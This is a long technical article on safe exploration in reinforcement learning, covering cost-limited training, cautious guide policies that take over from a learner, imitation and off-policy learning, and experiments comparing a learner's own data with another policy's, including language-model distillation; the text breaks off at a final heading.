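# Safe exploration with a guide: how much a reinforcement learner should act for itself

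## The learner, the guide and the safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts to score higher in future. Safe exploration is the problem of doing this without causing unacceptable harm along the way. The problem arises because the program has to try things before it knows which are dangerous. Outside a simulator, its mistakes can hurt people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of its training while people work nearby.

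One common remedy is to let a second, cautious program (the guide) act in place of the beginner (the learner) for part of the training. The guide prevents accidents, but the learner then has to learn from the guide's experience, which often teaches it less per step than its own. Whoever sets up the training has to decide how much the learner should act for itself.

### A robot crossing a room

The simplest robot in Safety Gym can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Its task is to reach a marked spot on the floor. Circles on the floor mark hazards that the robot should stay out of, although nothing physically stops it from driving in. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the setup in detail.

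The state is the situation at one moment: where the robot, the goal and the hazards are, and how fast the robot is moving. The robot has only sensor readings, but much of the theory assumes that these reveal the full state, a simplification that Murphy (2024) makes explicit in *Reinforcement Learning*. An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions, and is now usually a neural network. The reward is the score for a single step. The robot earns a little for moving towards the goal and more for arriving, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. An episode is one attempt of 1,000 steps, and each starts with a new room layout.

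A value function gives the expected total reward from following a policy from a given state onwards. A robot just outside the goal with a clear path is in a high-value state even if it has earned nothing yet. Value depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same spot has a higher value under a policy that drives straight to the goal than under one that keeps far away from every hazard. In most of the mathematics, later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay.

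Many methods also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the training program draws on repeatedly. Each entry records the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. Reusing these steps makes learning more efficient, and it also matters for safety. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods with neither a model of the environment nor a buffer must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

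### Choosing the outcome instead of the fine

The obvious way to keep the robot out of the hazards is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it enters one, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Ray and colleagues add that too heavy a fine can prevent the learner from learning anything. No designer can tell in advance which fine will produce the desired collision rate. Even a fine that eventually produces a careful driver doesn't limit collisions during training.

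Constrained reinforcement learning turns the choice round. The designer picks the acceptable collision rate, and the training program moves the fine up or down until the car meets it. This requires a second signal beside the reward, the cost, which in Safety Gym is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. It also requires a number d, the cost limit. A constrained Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which one state follows another, the reward, the cost, the limit d and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The task is to find the policy that will

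maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where r and c are the reward and the cost at each step and E is the average over everything random in the policy and the environment. In words: among all policies whose expected cost stays within the limit, find the one with the highest expected reward.

A discounted limit hardly restrains a robot late in a long episode. With γ = 0.99, a robot that spends the first 25 steps of an episode inside a hazard incurs a discounted cost of about 22, but only about 0.15 if the 25 steps start at step 500. It therefore matters whether a safety claim refers to a discounted sum or a plain count. Ray and colleagues use the plain count in their experiments, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5% of all steps.

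Respecting a limit usually reduces reward. On the 18 Safety Gym environments with hazards or other dangers, Ray and colleagues compared a standard algorithm that ignored the limit with a version that adjusted a penalty for unsafe behavior during training. The second version exceeded the limit by less than 3% as much as the first, and earned 24% as much reward. Methods developed since that 2019 study do better, but a robot allowed to drive through hazards will still often reach its goals sooner.

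### What a limit permits

A limit on expected cost allows some unsafe steps and lets them bunch together. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a small example. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right does neither. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right in every episode. If only the average damage has to stay within c, the best policy is to go left with probability c/(1+c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6. Damage then averages 5 per episode, but one episode in six has none and about one in seven has more than 10.

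Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways to write down a safety limit. Four of them cover most of the ground:

| Limit on | Condition | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | Average total cost is at most d | Single episodes far above d, if others stay below it |
| Probability of any unsafe state | At most a share δ of episodes contain one | Any amount of harm within that share |
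| Total cost, with certainty | Every episode stays within d | Some unsafe steps in every episode |
| Cost at each step, with certainty | No step exceeds a threshold | No unsafe step at all, if the threshold is zero |

Banning every unsafe step suits work in which a single error ruins the whole effort. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples.

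An expected-cost limit can enforce a probability limit only if it is very tight. The chance of at least one unsafe state in an episode cannot exceed the average number of unsafe states, so holding the average to δ also holds the chance to δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost signal. For an episode of T+1 states, each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1), each safe one costs −δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, meeting this constraint guarantees the probability limit. To make sure that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step, the robot in the room would need a limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, 500 times stricter than the usual 25. This would also rule out some policies that satisfy the 5% rule. For example, a policy that spent 20 steps in a hazard in one episode out of 20 would average 1 unsafe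 step per episode and exceed the limit.

### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

A learner can break the safety limit thousands of times during training and still end with a policy that respects it. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) builds on SAC-Lagrangian, a widely used constrained algorithm, but criticizes it for finding a safe policy only at the end of training. That may be good enough for a policy trained in simulation, but a robot that learns around people has to be safe while it learns.

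Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps in the whole run. A run meets their limit on average if this rate is at most 0.025. The measure has the advantage of counting every unsafe step, but they concede that it can hide instability and that a long run can average away a bad start. Their simpler robots train for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so the limit permits 250,000 unsafe steps. A run with 150 unsafe steps in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 11 in each of the rest would pass, even though its rate was six times the limit for the first tenth of training.

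The stricter standard is that the limit must hold in every episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, on the ground that poor performance during learning is tolerable but unsafe behaviour is not. This standard requires the policy used in episode n to have an expected cost within d, so a single unlucky episode can still exceed d. One episode per policy is not enough to verify that the standard is met. In most of their experiments, Wendl and colleagues estimate reward and cost from batches of 128 runs.

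### Who acts, and whose data it is

A guide need not be good at the learner's task. Yang and colleagues train theirs on the cost signal alone, in a simulator or laboratory where accidents are harmless, before anyone has specified the real task. It learns to move about widely and safely. The guides of Wendl and colleagues come from recorded data or imperfect simulators, and are made cautious to allow for errors in either. In one of their experiments, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The guide took a conservative route, and after training on the real car, the final policy earned about twice the guide's reward. A person who can take the controls can also be a guide.

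The guide's safety is an assumption that can fail. The guarantee of Yang and colleagues holds only if the real environment produces costs in the same way as the training environment and has a limit at least as loose. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) assumes less, treating its guide as a source of reasonable habits from a related task rather than an infallible safety expert.

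The behaviour policy chooses the actions during training. It may be the learner, the guide or a mixture of the two, in which case a handover rule determines which of them acts at each moment. The kind of safety limit restricts which rules can be used. If 25 unsafe steps are allowed, the guide can wait for the first one before it takes over. Under a ban on unsafe steps, the rule must predict danger so that the guide can take over before one happens.

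The handover rule also determines what data the training produces. Steps where the learner chose the action are its own samples, and steps where the guide chose are guide samples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) quotes Sutton and Barto's definition, in which on-policy methods improve the policy that makes the decisions, while off-policy methods improve a different policy from the one that generated the data. A learner that trains on guide samples is therefore learning off-policy. So, to a lesser degree, is a learner that trains on its own old samples from a replay buffer, since its policy has changed. Off-policy methods tend to need fewer steps because they can use any experience. On-policy methods become biased when they train on data from another policy, unless the designer corrects for it.

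Training with a guide is difficult partly because the samples a method can use may not all help it equally. In one version of Yang and colleagues' method, the learner begins every episode and the guide takes over only after the first cost. They justify this order by remarking, in a parenthesis, that samples from the target policy (the learner) are "relatively more valuable", but they do not quantify the difference. If they are right, each step the guide takes makes training safer but slower, and a designer who hands over to the guide too readily may end up with a perfect safety record and a learner that cannot do the task.

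### Regret and the three expenses

Regret puts a figure on slow learning. It is the reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. If J* is the expected reward per episode of the best policy that respects the cost limit, and Jₙ is that of the policy that acts in episode n, the regret after N episodes is

R(N) = (J* − J₁) + (J* − J₂) + … + (J* − J_N)

Wendl and colleagues add the condition that the expected cost stay within d in every one of those episodes. Some earlier work asks only how good the final policy is, which leaves performance during training free to be arbitrarily bad. (Ray and colleagues speak of "safety regret" for their cost rate, which counts harm and has nothing to do with lost reward.)

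Suppose the best safe policy earns 20 per episode and the guide earns 10. If the guide always acts, regret grows by 10 every episode. Now suppose a learner acting alone would start at 0 and climb steadily to 20 over 60 episodes. Its total regret would be higher than the guide's at first, equal it at about 600 by episode 60, and stop growing after that. On reward alone, the learner should act from the first episode, but it would do harm in the early ones.

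Training with a guide therefore uses environment steps, unsafe events and the guide's time, and reducing one of these often increases another. Environment steps that run quickly in simulation can take a long time on hardware. The race car of Wendl and colleagues makes 60 decisions a second, so the ten million steps of a Safety Gym run would take it 46 hours of uninterrupted driving. An unsafe event is whatever the designer chose to count in the cost signal, so how serious it is depends on that choice.

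Of the three, papers most often leave out the guide's time, which may be the scarcest if the guide is a person. If the guide is a neural network, running it takes little compute, but each step it takes is still a step on which the learner did not act. Yang and colleagues compare their method with Expert Guided Policy Optimization, which explicitly limits how often the expert intervenes. For the comparison, they replaced that limit with their own safety limit and no longer tried to minimise interventions. They also don't count the steps used to train their guide, arguing that one guide can serve many later tasks. That is fair if it does, but the training steps should be counted when somebody builds a guide for a single robot in a single room.

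## Why the learner's own samples are often worth more

When Yang and colleagues let the guide collect all the data, their training runs stayed safe, but the learner never found a policy that was both safe and optimal. The guide's data may have fallen short in three ways. It may have left out the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. It may have left out actions that the guide never takes, so the learner could not check what those actions are worth. It may also have included the learner's preferred actions so rarely that most of the data had little bearing on the learner's policy. Each of these explanations depends on assumptions that hold for only some training methods.

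### Mistakes the guide never had to correct

The clearest case is imitation, in which the learner tries to copy the guide. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner trains on pairs of a state and the action the guide chose there. Suppose the trained learner disagrees with the guide in only 1% of the states on the guide's path. In a 100-step episode, one might expect one mistake.

That would be right if the learner stayed on the guide's path. But its first mistake may take it closer to a hazard than the guide ever went, and the 1% error rate doesn't apply there. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can then grow with the square of the episode's length. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance of a mistake at each step on the guide's path. A learner that leaves the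 path at step t makes T − t + 1 mistakes, so the expected number is at most

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this sum is 50.5. The exact figure is 37, and the sum is higher because it ignores that the learner can leave the path for the first time only once. Mistakes grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is easier to see when they are rare. With ε = 0.0001, the learner makes about 0.5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 2 in 200 steps.

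Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as T²ε, which is 100 in the example. This bound is higher because ε is now an average over the episode, and the mistakes may all fall on the step where they do the most harm. Suppose a learner always errs on the first step but would never err on the other 99 steps of the guide's path. Its average error is 1%, but in the worst case the first error leads it to get all 100 steps wrong.

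Now suppose the learner's error ε is 1% on the states it visits itself. Start with an episode in which the guide takes all T = 100 steps, and hand the steps to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover changes the outcome only if the learner picks a different action from the guide at that step, which happens with probability ε on average. If one different action can lose at most u when the guide acts from then on, each handover adds at most uε to the loss on average, and the total loss is at most uTε. If a wrong action loses one unit because the guide can correct it immediately, the learner loses at most 1 unit per episode on average.

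This argument holds only if mistakes are recoverable. A robot that has drifted towards a hazard can turn back, so u is small. If one wrong action can spoil the whole episode, u is as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce the error on the learner's own states. In the first round the guide acts, and the learner trains on the recordings. In each later round the learner acts, the guide labels every state with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies falls short of the guide by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on the pooled states of all rounds. Those states are more varied than the guide's, so an error of 1% may be harder to reach,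 and using 0.01 in both bounds makes DAgger look somewhat better than it should.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple controller learned to copy it. More laps by the person did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the guide was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner trained only on the program's games often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position the program had never been in.

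The benefit was much smaller in a handwriting test, in which the learner read a word letter by letter and used its previous answer as a clue. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, whereas a wrong turn changes the kart controller's entire input.

### When copying is good enough

For over a decade, the standard theoretical argument for letting a learner visit its own states was that its loss could otherwise grow with the square of T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this argument proves less than it seems to. The paper counts episodes with any disagreement between the learner and the guide, while the older analysis counts individual steps. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the share of episodes with a disagreement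 is the same whichever of them is acting. If that share is 1% and an episode can lose at most 100 units, the average loss is at most 1 unit.

The earlier arithmetic is still correct: an error of 1% at every step produces a disagreement in 63% of 100-step episodes. But training need not leave an error of that kind. If the learner trains by maximising the probability it gives to the recorded actions, a very common method, then with probability at least 1 − δ

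loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where n is the number of recorded episodes, R is the most reward an episode can hold and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. With up to one unit of reward per step, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T. Episode length has no other effect as long as |Π| stays the same.

The result requires that the guide always take the same action in the same state, that one of the available policies match the guide exactly, and that the learner use the same network at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that under these conditions no method that lets the learner visit its own states can do better in general, even if mistakes are easy to recover from. The gap returns if the learner has a separate policy for each step. If no available policy matches the guide, behaviour cloning can again lose an amount that grows with T². This probably applies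 to the kart, because its controller was a linear function of pixel colours and could hardly have reproduced a person's steering. If the guide acts partly at random, the number of episodes needed can also grow with T², but this is true for both kinds of learner.

In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow noticeably with the length of the episode. They had given the learner the same network design as the guide, so an exact match was possible. They still expect interaction to help in practice, and construct a two-step example in which it does. The guide's first move follows a complicated random pattern, and a learner that only has recordings needs a great many to copy it. A learner that acts for itself can ignore the pattern and learn in only a few episodes how to correct its position at the second step.

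Safe exploration differs from all of this in that the learner is supposed to end up better than the guide. Any improvement takes the learner off the guide's path, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed recordings, presents the T² bound as a warning rather than a result about reinforcement learning. DAgger's uTε guarantee doesn't carry over either, because a reinforcement learner receives rewards instead of the guide's corrections. The problem of unfamiliar states does carry over, and it becomes more serious the more the learner improves.

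### Actions the guide never tried

To do better than the guide, a learner has to compare actions. Many methods use an action value for this, written Q(s, a), which is the value of state s when the next action is a and the policy chooses all later ones. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. Using one estimate as the target for another in this way is known as bootstrapping.

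Suppose the robot faces two hazards with a narrow gap between them. The guide always drives round them, which is worth 10. Driving through the gap is worth only 4, because the robot usually has to back out. No recording shows the robot trying the gap, so the network extrapolates from other situations and estimates its value at, say, 15. The maximum is now 15, so with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the previous step is about 14.9 when it should be 9.9. That estimate then inflates the one before it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximisation selects the most optimistic error and bootstrapping spreads it.

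This can happen even when the network's estimates are not too high on average. If ten untried actions are all worth 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 11.5.

More recordings of the same kind don't help, because none of them shows the robot in the gap. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a simulated running robot learned from fixed data. Its real performance improved, then fell sharply as training continued, and larger data sets generally did not prevent the fall. The problem persists, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again traces overestimated values to actions unlike those in the data.

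A learner that acts for itself drives into the gap because its estimate of 15 is too high. It receives 4, and the estimate comes down. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback. It works only for overestimates, since a learner avoids an action that it wrongly believes to be bad and has to explore deliberately to find the mistake. The learner must also be in control when the robot approaches the gap. If the guide always takes over at that point, the estimate stays at 15, and the learner will drive in as soon as it is on its own. A learned estimate of cost that is too low would also go uncorrected, although correcting it this way would take an unsafe event.

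The guide's recordings lack coverage here. Coverage is how well a data set includes the states and actions that the learner will meet or must compare. Data can cover a state well but miss some of the actions possible there. For example, the guide may have passed the gap hundreds of times without ever driving in. Data from a single policy is especially likely to be narrow. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) warns that a learner trained on such data easily strays outside it once it starts to act, and that updates based on the inaccurate values there can destroy a good initial policy.

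Acting on an overestimate does not always correct it. The learner sees the true reward if an episode has only one step, but in a longer episode it sees one reward and then relies on its own estimate of everything that follows, which may also be wrong. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states in which the learner starts at the root and receives a reward only at one of the four leaves. It passes through the root in every episode but reaches any particular leaf much less often. The values at the leaves therefore stay wrong for a long time, and the learner keeps updating the root towards them. Because one network represents all the states, an update to one can also make the value of another less accurate. In some of their experiments, the error grew in the states the learner visited most.

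A learner's own samples reliably correct an overestimate only if its estimates for later states are already roughly right. However, *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) attributes more of the damage to the network's extrapolation to rarely tried actions than to bootstrapping, which amplifies the resulting errors.

### How many guide episodes make one of the learner's

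Some methods avoid guessing about untried actions by reweighting the actions the guide took. If the learner would choose an action five times as often as the guide, each recording of it counts five times. This factor is the importance ratio, the learner's probability of the action divided by the guide's. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at its steps. With these weights, the guide's episodes give an estimate of the learner's expected reward that is correct on average, provided the guide sometimes takes every action the learner might take. If the guide never drives into the gap, the ratio for that action would require dividing by zero, and reweighting cannot help.

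The price is noise, because a few heavily weighted episodes dominate the result. The effective sample size measures how many of the learner's own episodes would give a similarly precise estimate. For n episodes with weights w, it is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

or approximately n divided by the mean squared weight, since the weights average 1. This is a rule of thumb, because the true precision also depends on how the rewards vary.

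Suppose the robot meets a gap at every step, and the guide drives through with probability 0.1 and round with probability 0.9. The learner does each with probability 0.5. The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for driving through and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for driving round. The mean squared weight on the guide's data is

0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56² ≈ 2.78

When episodes last one step, 1,000 guide episodes are therefore worth 1,000/2.78, or about 360, of the learner's own. With five steps, the mean squared weight is 2.78⁵, or about 165, so they are worth about 6. With ten steps, they are worth less than a twentieth of one learner episode.

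The recordings may not show how severe the problem is. The learner would drive through all five gaps in 3% of its episodes. The guide does so in one episode in 100,000, and that episode would have a weight of 3,125. A set of 1,000 guide episodes almost certainly contains none, so the reweighted average leaves out this part of the learner's behaviour. The effective sample size calculated from the recorded weights will also tend to be higher than 6, because the largest weights are missing.

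One way to reduce the noise is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. In the example, the guide's data is then worth 360 episodes for the first reward but only 6 for the fifth. Levine and colleagues report that such estimates are still too noisy for many practical problems. Other methods correct for the choice of action but not for the guide's mixture of states, which reduces noise but adds bias. Capping large ratios, as Yang and colleagues do, has the same effect. Q-learning avoids this loss of data because it can learn from single steps without multiplying ratios, but it is exposed to the overestimates described above.

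### More valuable to which learner, and when

The worth of the guide's data depends on how far the learner's policy is from the guide's. In the example with the gaps, only the learner's probability of driving through has to change:

| Learner's probability of driving through | Worth of 1,000 guide episodes, one step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 590 |
| 0.1 (same as the guide) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
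| 0.25 | 800 | 328 |
| 0.5 | 360 | 6 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

A learner that starts as a copy of the guide begins in the second row of the table and moves down as it gradually comes to prefer the gap. At first the guide's episodes are as good as the learner's own for judging the learner's policy, but by the end they are almost useless. The learner's old samples also lose value, but more slowly. If it now drives through the gap with probability 0.5, 1,000 five-step episodes from when that probability was 0.25 are still worth about 237 episodes from its current policy.

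The difference in value also varies from state to state. Who collected a step matters near the gap, where the guide and the learner choose different actions, but not on open floor, where both drive straight ahead. A high overall share of own samples is therefore little use if the guide always takes over where the learner has something to learn.

Early in training, the guide's samples can be worth more, since a beginner may never get far enough to see anything useful. Ross and colleagues found a small advantage of this kind in Super Mario Bros. In one variant of DAgger, the guide's probability of choosing each action was one half in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage with this variant, against 2,980 when the learner acted alone from the second round. They suggest that the early learner got stuck at obstacles and collected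 the same data repeatedly, and that an occasional action by the guide freed it to collect something new. When the guide's share fell by only a tenth each round, the learner improved much more slowly and was still getting better when the experiment ended after 20 rounds.

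## Experiments that compare own experience with another's

If overestimates and gaps in coverage are as harmful as the theory suggests, a learner should do worse on another policy's data than on its own. Testing this means changing only which policy collects the data. Researchers have run such comparisons with video games, simulated robots and language models. They measured how much the learner learned but not how safely, and they set no cost limits. The policies that supplied the data were mostly skilled at the task, whereas a guide in safe exploration may be cautious without being skilled.

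### Two networks, one player

Ostrovski and colleagues took their design from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one decided where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In the machine version, two networks of the same design start with different random weights. The active network plays an Atari game and trains on its own play. The passive network trains on the same batches in the same order. It plays only in tests, and data from those tests is never used for training.

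Both networks used Double DQN, a version of Q-learning, in runs of 200 million steps. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn from data that was good enough for the active network. After 100 million steps, the two networks favoured different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their values were similar for the actions that the active network usually took, but differed more for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and these errors grew as training continued.

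Ostrovski and colleagues tested bootstrapping, the data and the network as possible causes. To isolate bootstrapping, they trained the passive network on the active network's targets instead of its own. Both networks then received identical states, actions and targets, and the passive one no longer overestimated values compared with the active one. It still failed to learn in all but the easiest games, so bootstrapping was not the main cause.

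To test the role of the data, they made the active network act at random more often, so the data included more of the actions it would normally avoid. The passive network's score, as a fraction of the active network's, rose substantially. Randomness in the game itself had no such effect. In that test, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the one the player chose, which does not lead the active network to choose anything new.

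The gap between the active and passive networks also depended on their design. In small control tasks, it was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. The passive network did as well as the active one when they shared every layer but the last, so that the passive one trained only a linear function of features the active one had learned. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so the gap was not simply due to too little training.

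In another variant, the passive network copied the active network's values for every available action, including those the active network did not take. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. The gap apparently arose partly because the passive network lacked information about the actions not taken. A guide that can score those actions may be able to supply some of that information without handing over control.

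### A good policy that decays

Starting the learner as a copy of its guide does not reliably avoid the problem. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network normally and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on that play. At first, the data was exactly what the copy would have collected itself, but in all but the easiest games, the copy's performance collapsed soon after the split.

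The maximum in Q-learning did not cause the collapse. In a further test, the copy only learned to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, which involves neither a maximum nor bootstrapping. Its predictions for the recorded play became accurate, but its performance still collapsed when it chose the action with the highest prediction, because the predictions for rare actions were sometimes much too high. Recordings that are ideal for evaluating the current policy can therefore lack the information needed to improve it.

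### How much own data is enough

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much of its own data the passive network needed to avoid the failure. They let both networks play and fill separate buffers. The active network trained on its own buffer, and the passive network trained on a random mixture of the two. The gap between the networks shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data was its own, and disappeared when half was.

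These percentages describe the makeup of the training batches, not the share of time in control, so they don't show that a guide can act for 80% of the time with little harm to learning. Both networks were playing, so the learner may have acted for far more steps than its share of the batches suggests. The other player also differed from a cautious guide, because it was a copy of the same algorithm learning the same game.

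Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, came closer to measuring the share of steps. They used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) and trains its policy on imagined episodes. On 31 robot and game tasks, learners that had only another learner's recordings generally did worse than the learner that made them, even though an environment's physics is the same whoever collects the data. In a simple maze, the places on the active learner's final route appeared in its data a median of 650 times. A passive learner with the full recordings never reached the goal, and the median for its route was about 55. Chen and colleagues attribute the passive learners' worse results to the lack of corrective feedback, in this case on errors in the world model.

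They then let the passive learner act for 2,000 steps at regular intervals. When these steps made up 10% of the data, the learner generally caught up with the active one. An adaptive rule let the learner collect data when the world model's error on the learner's own test episodes was more than 1.35 times its error on the recordings. With this rule, the learner needed to collect only 5.67% of the data itself on average, ranging from 0.5% in the game Space Invaders to 9.8% in a task where a robot arm moves an object.

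The adaptive rule runs four test episodes after every 5,000 training steps, and the 5.67% excludes them. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, the tests in a run of a million training steps would put the learner in control for 800,000 steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule needs these tests and suggest running them less often. In a simulator the tests take only computing time, but on a real robot each one risks an accident.

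### Large and varied recordings

Passive learning sometimes succeeds. Agarwal and colleagues (2020) trained networks entirely on recorded Atari play, and their best method outperformed strong standard algorithms. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the size of the data set explains the difference from their own results. They report that the recordings in that study covered 200 million steps from an entire training run, whereas their own passive networks learned from the latest million steps.

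They tested this by giving the passive network a larger buffer. This helped somewhat, but seemed mostly to delay the decline rather than prevent it. The variety of the data probably matters as well as the amount. The copied network decayed faster when trained on an unlimited stream of play from one frozen policy than on a fixed buffer of a million steps that the network had collected while its policy was still changing. A guide that never changes is similar to the frozen policy.

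The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest that variety in the data matters more than skill. They used the second half of the active learner's recordings, when it had become good at the task, as a stand-in for expert data. Passive learners did worse on this half than on the full recordings. They did much better on data from an agent that sought out situations its world model predicted poorly. Too much exploration was wasteful on difficult tasks, where most of it was unrelated to the goal, and on one of these tasks a mixture of exploration and task reward worked better. A cautious guide tends to produce less varied data. The guide of Yang and colleagues, which learns to move about widely as well as safely, should hinder a learner less than one that always takes the same safe route.

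### Language models that learn from stronger ones

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. In distillation, a weaker model (the learner) learns from a stronger one (the guide). The guide can write answers for the learner to imitate, or the learner can write its own answers while the guide scores each token. The second method, on-policy distillation, closely resembles DAgger.

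Training a model on its own answers, as on-policy distillation does, can take much less computing than imitating a guide. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after learning from 400,000 answers written by a guide. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The company estimated that imitation alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computing. But it extrapolated this estimate instead of running the experiment, and the two methods also differed in how the model's errors were measured, so the saving can't be credited only to the use of the model's own answers.

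Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained models of about one billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They varied whether the learner or the guide wrote the answers and kept the rest of the training the same. The best average accuracy was 72% with the learner's answers and 73% with the guide's.

The way of measuring disagreement with the guide mattered more. Forward KL divergence is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of

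guide's probability × log(guide's probability / learner's probability)

Reverse KL divergence swaps the positions of the two models in the forward KL formula. With forward KL, accuracy was between 71% and 73% whichever model wrote the answers. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, and at the lower of two learning rates it was clearly higher when the learner wrote more of the text.

This is because reverse KL weights the correction to each token by the learner's own probability for it. Suppose the guide gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, but the learner gives one of them only 0.001. Forward KL pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.499, and reverse KL with a strength of about 0.007. Reverse KL mostly corrects tokens that are likely under the learner but not under the guide, so it depends more on visiting the states where the learner would write them.

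*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) fits this pattern. It used reverse KL to combine several specialist guides into one model that handles text and images. The model started at an average score of 67.6. After 50 updates on the same questions in the same order, it averaged 69.8 when trained on its own answers and 68.6 when trained on the guides' answers. However, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that carefully tuned training on guide-written answers could match on-policy distillation.

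These gaps are much smaller than those in the Atari experiments, probably because the learner receives more information. At every step, the guide supplies a probability for each token it could have written, so the recordings also include information about the tokens it didn't write. The passive Atari network that copied values for every action had a similar advantage. The answers in Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments were also short, averaging roughly 100 tokens, so mistakes had few steps over which to accumulate. With mathematical answers averaging 622 tokens, a learner that wrote its own answers and used reverse KL did best, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once.

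Learners benefited more clearly from training on their own answers when the problems were harder. Those trained on their own answers to arithmetic puzzles with three numbers scored 10–15% higher on puzzles with four than those trained on the guide's answers. This advantage did not reliably last after further reinforcement learning on the four-number puzzles. Some of the best final results came from learners that had trained on the guide's answers and could solve almost none of the four-number puzzles before this further training.

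A weak learner's own text can also be poor material to learn from. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that such a learner starts to produce faulty or meaningless text, and proposes choosing each token from a weighted average of the learner's and the guide's probabilities. This keeps the text sensible without taking it too far from what the learner would write. But Piskorz and colleagues saw learners using forward KL go through a period of largely incoherent writing and still reach good accuracy.

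### When the learner never succeeds alone

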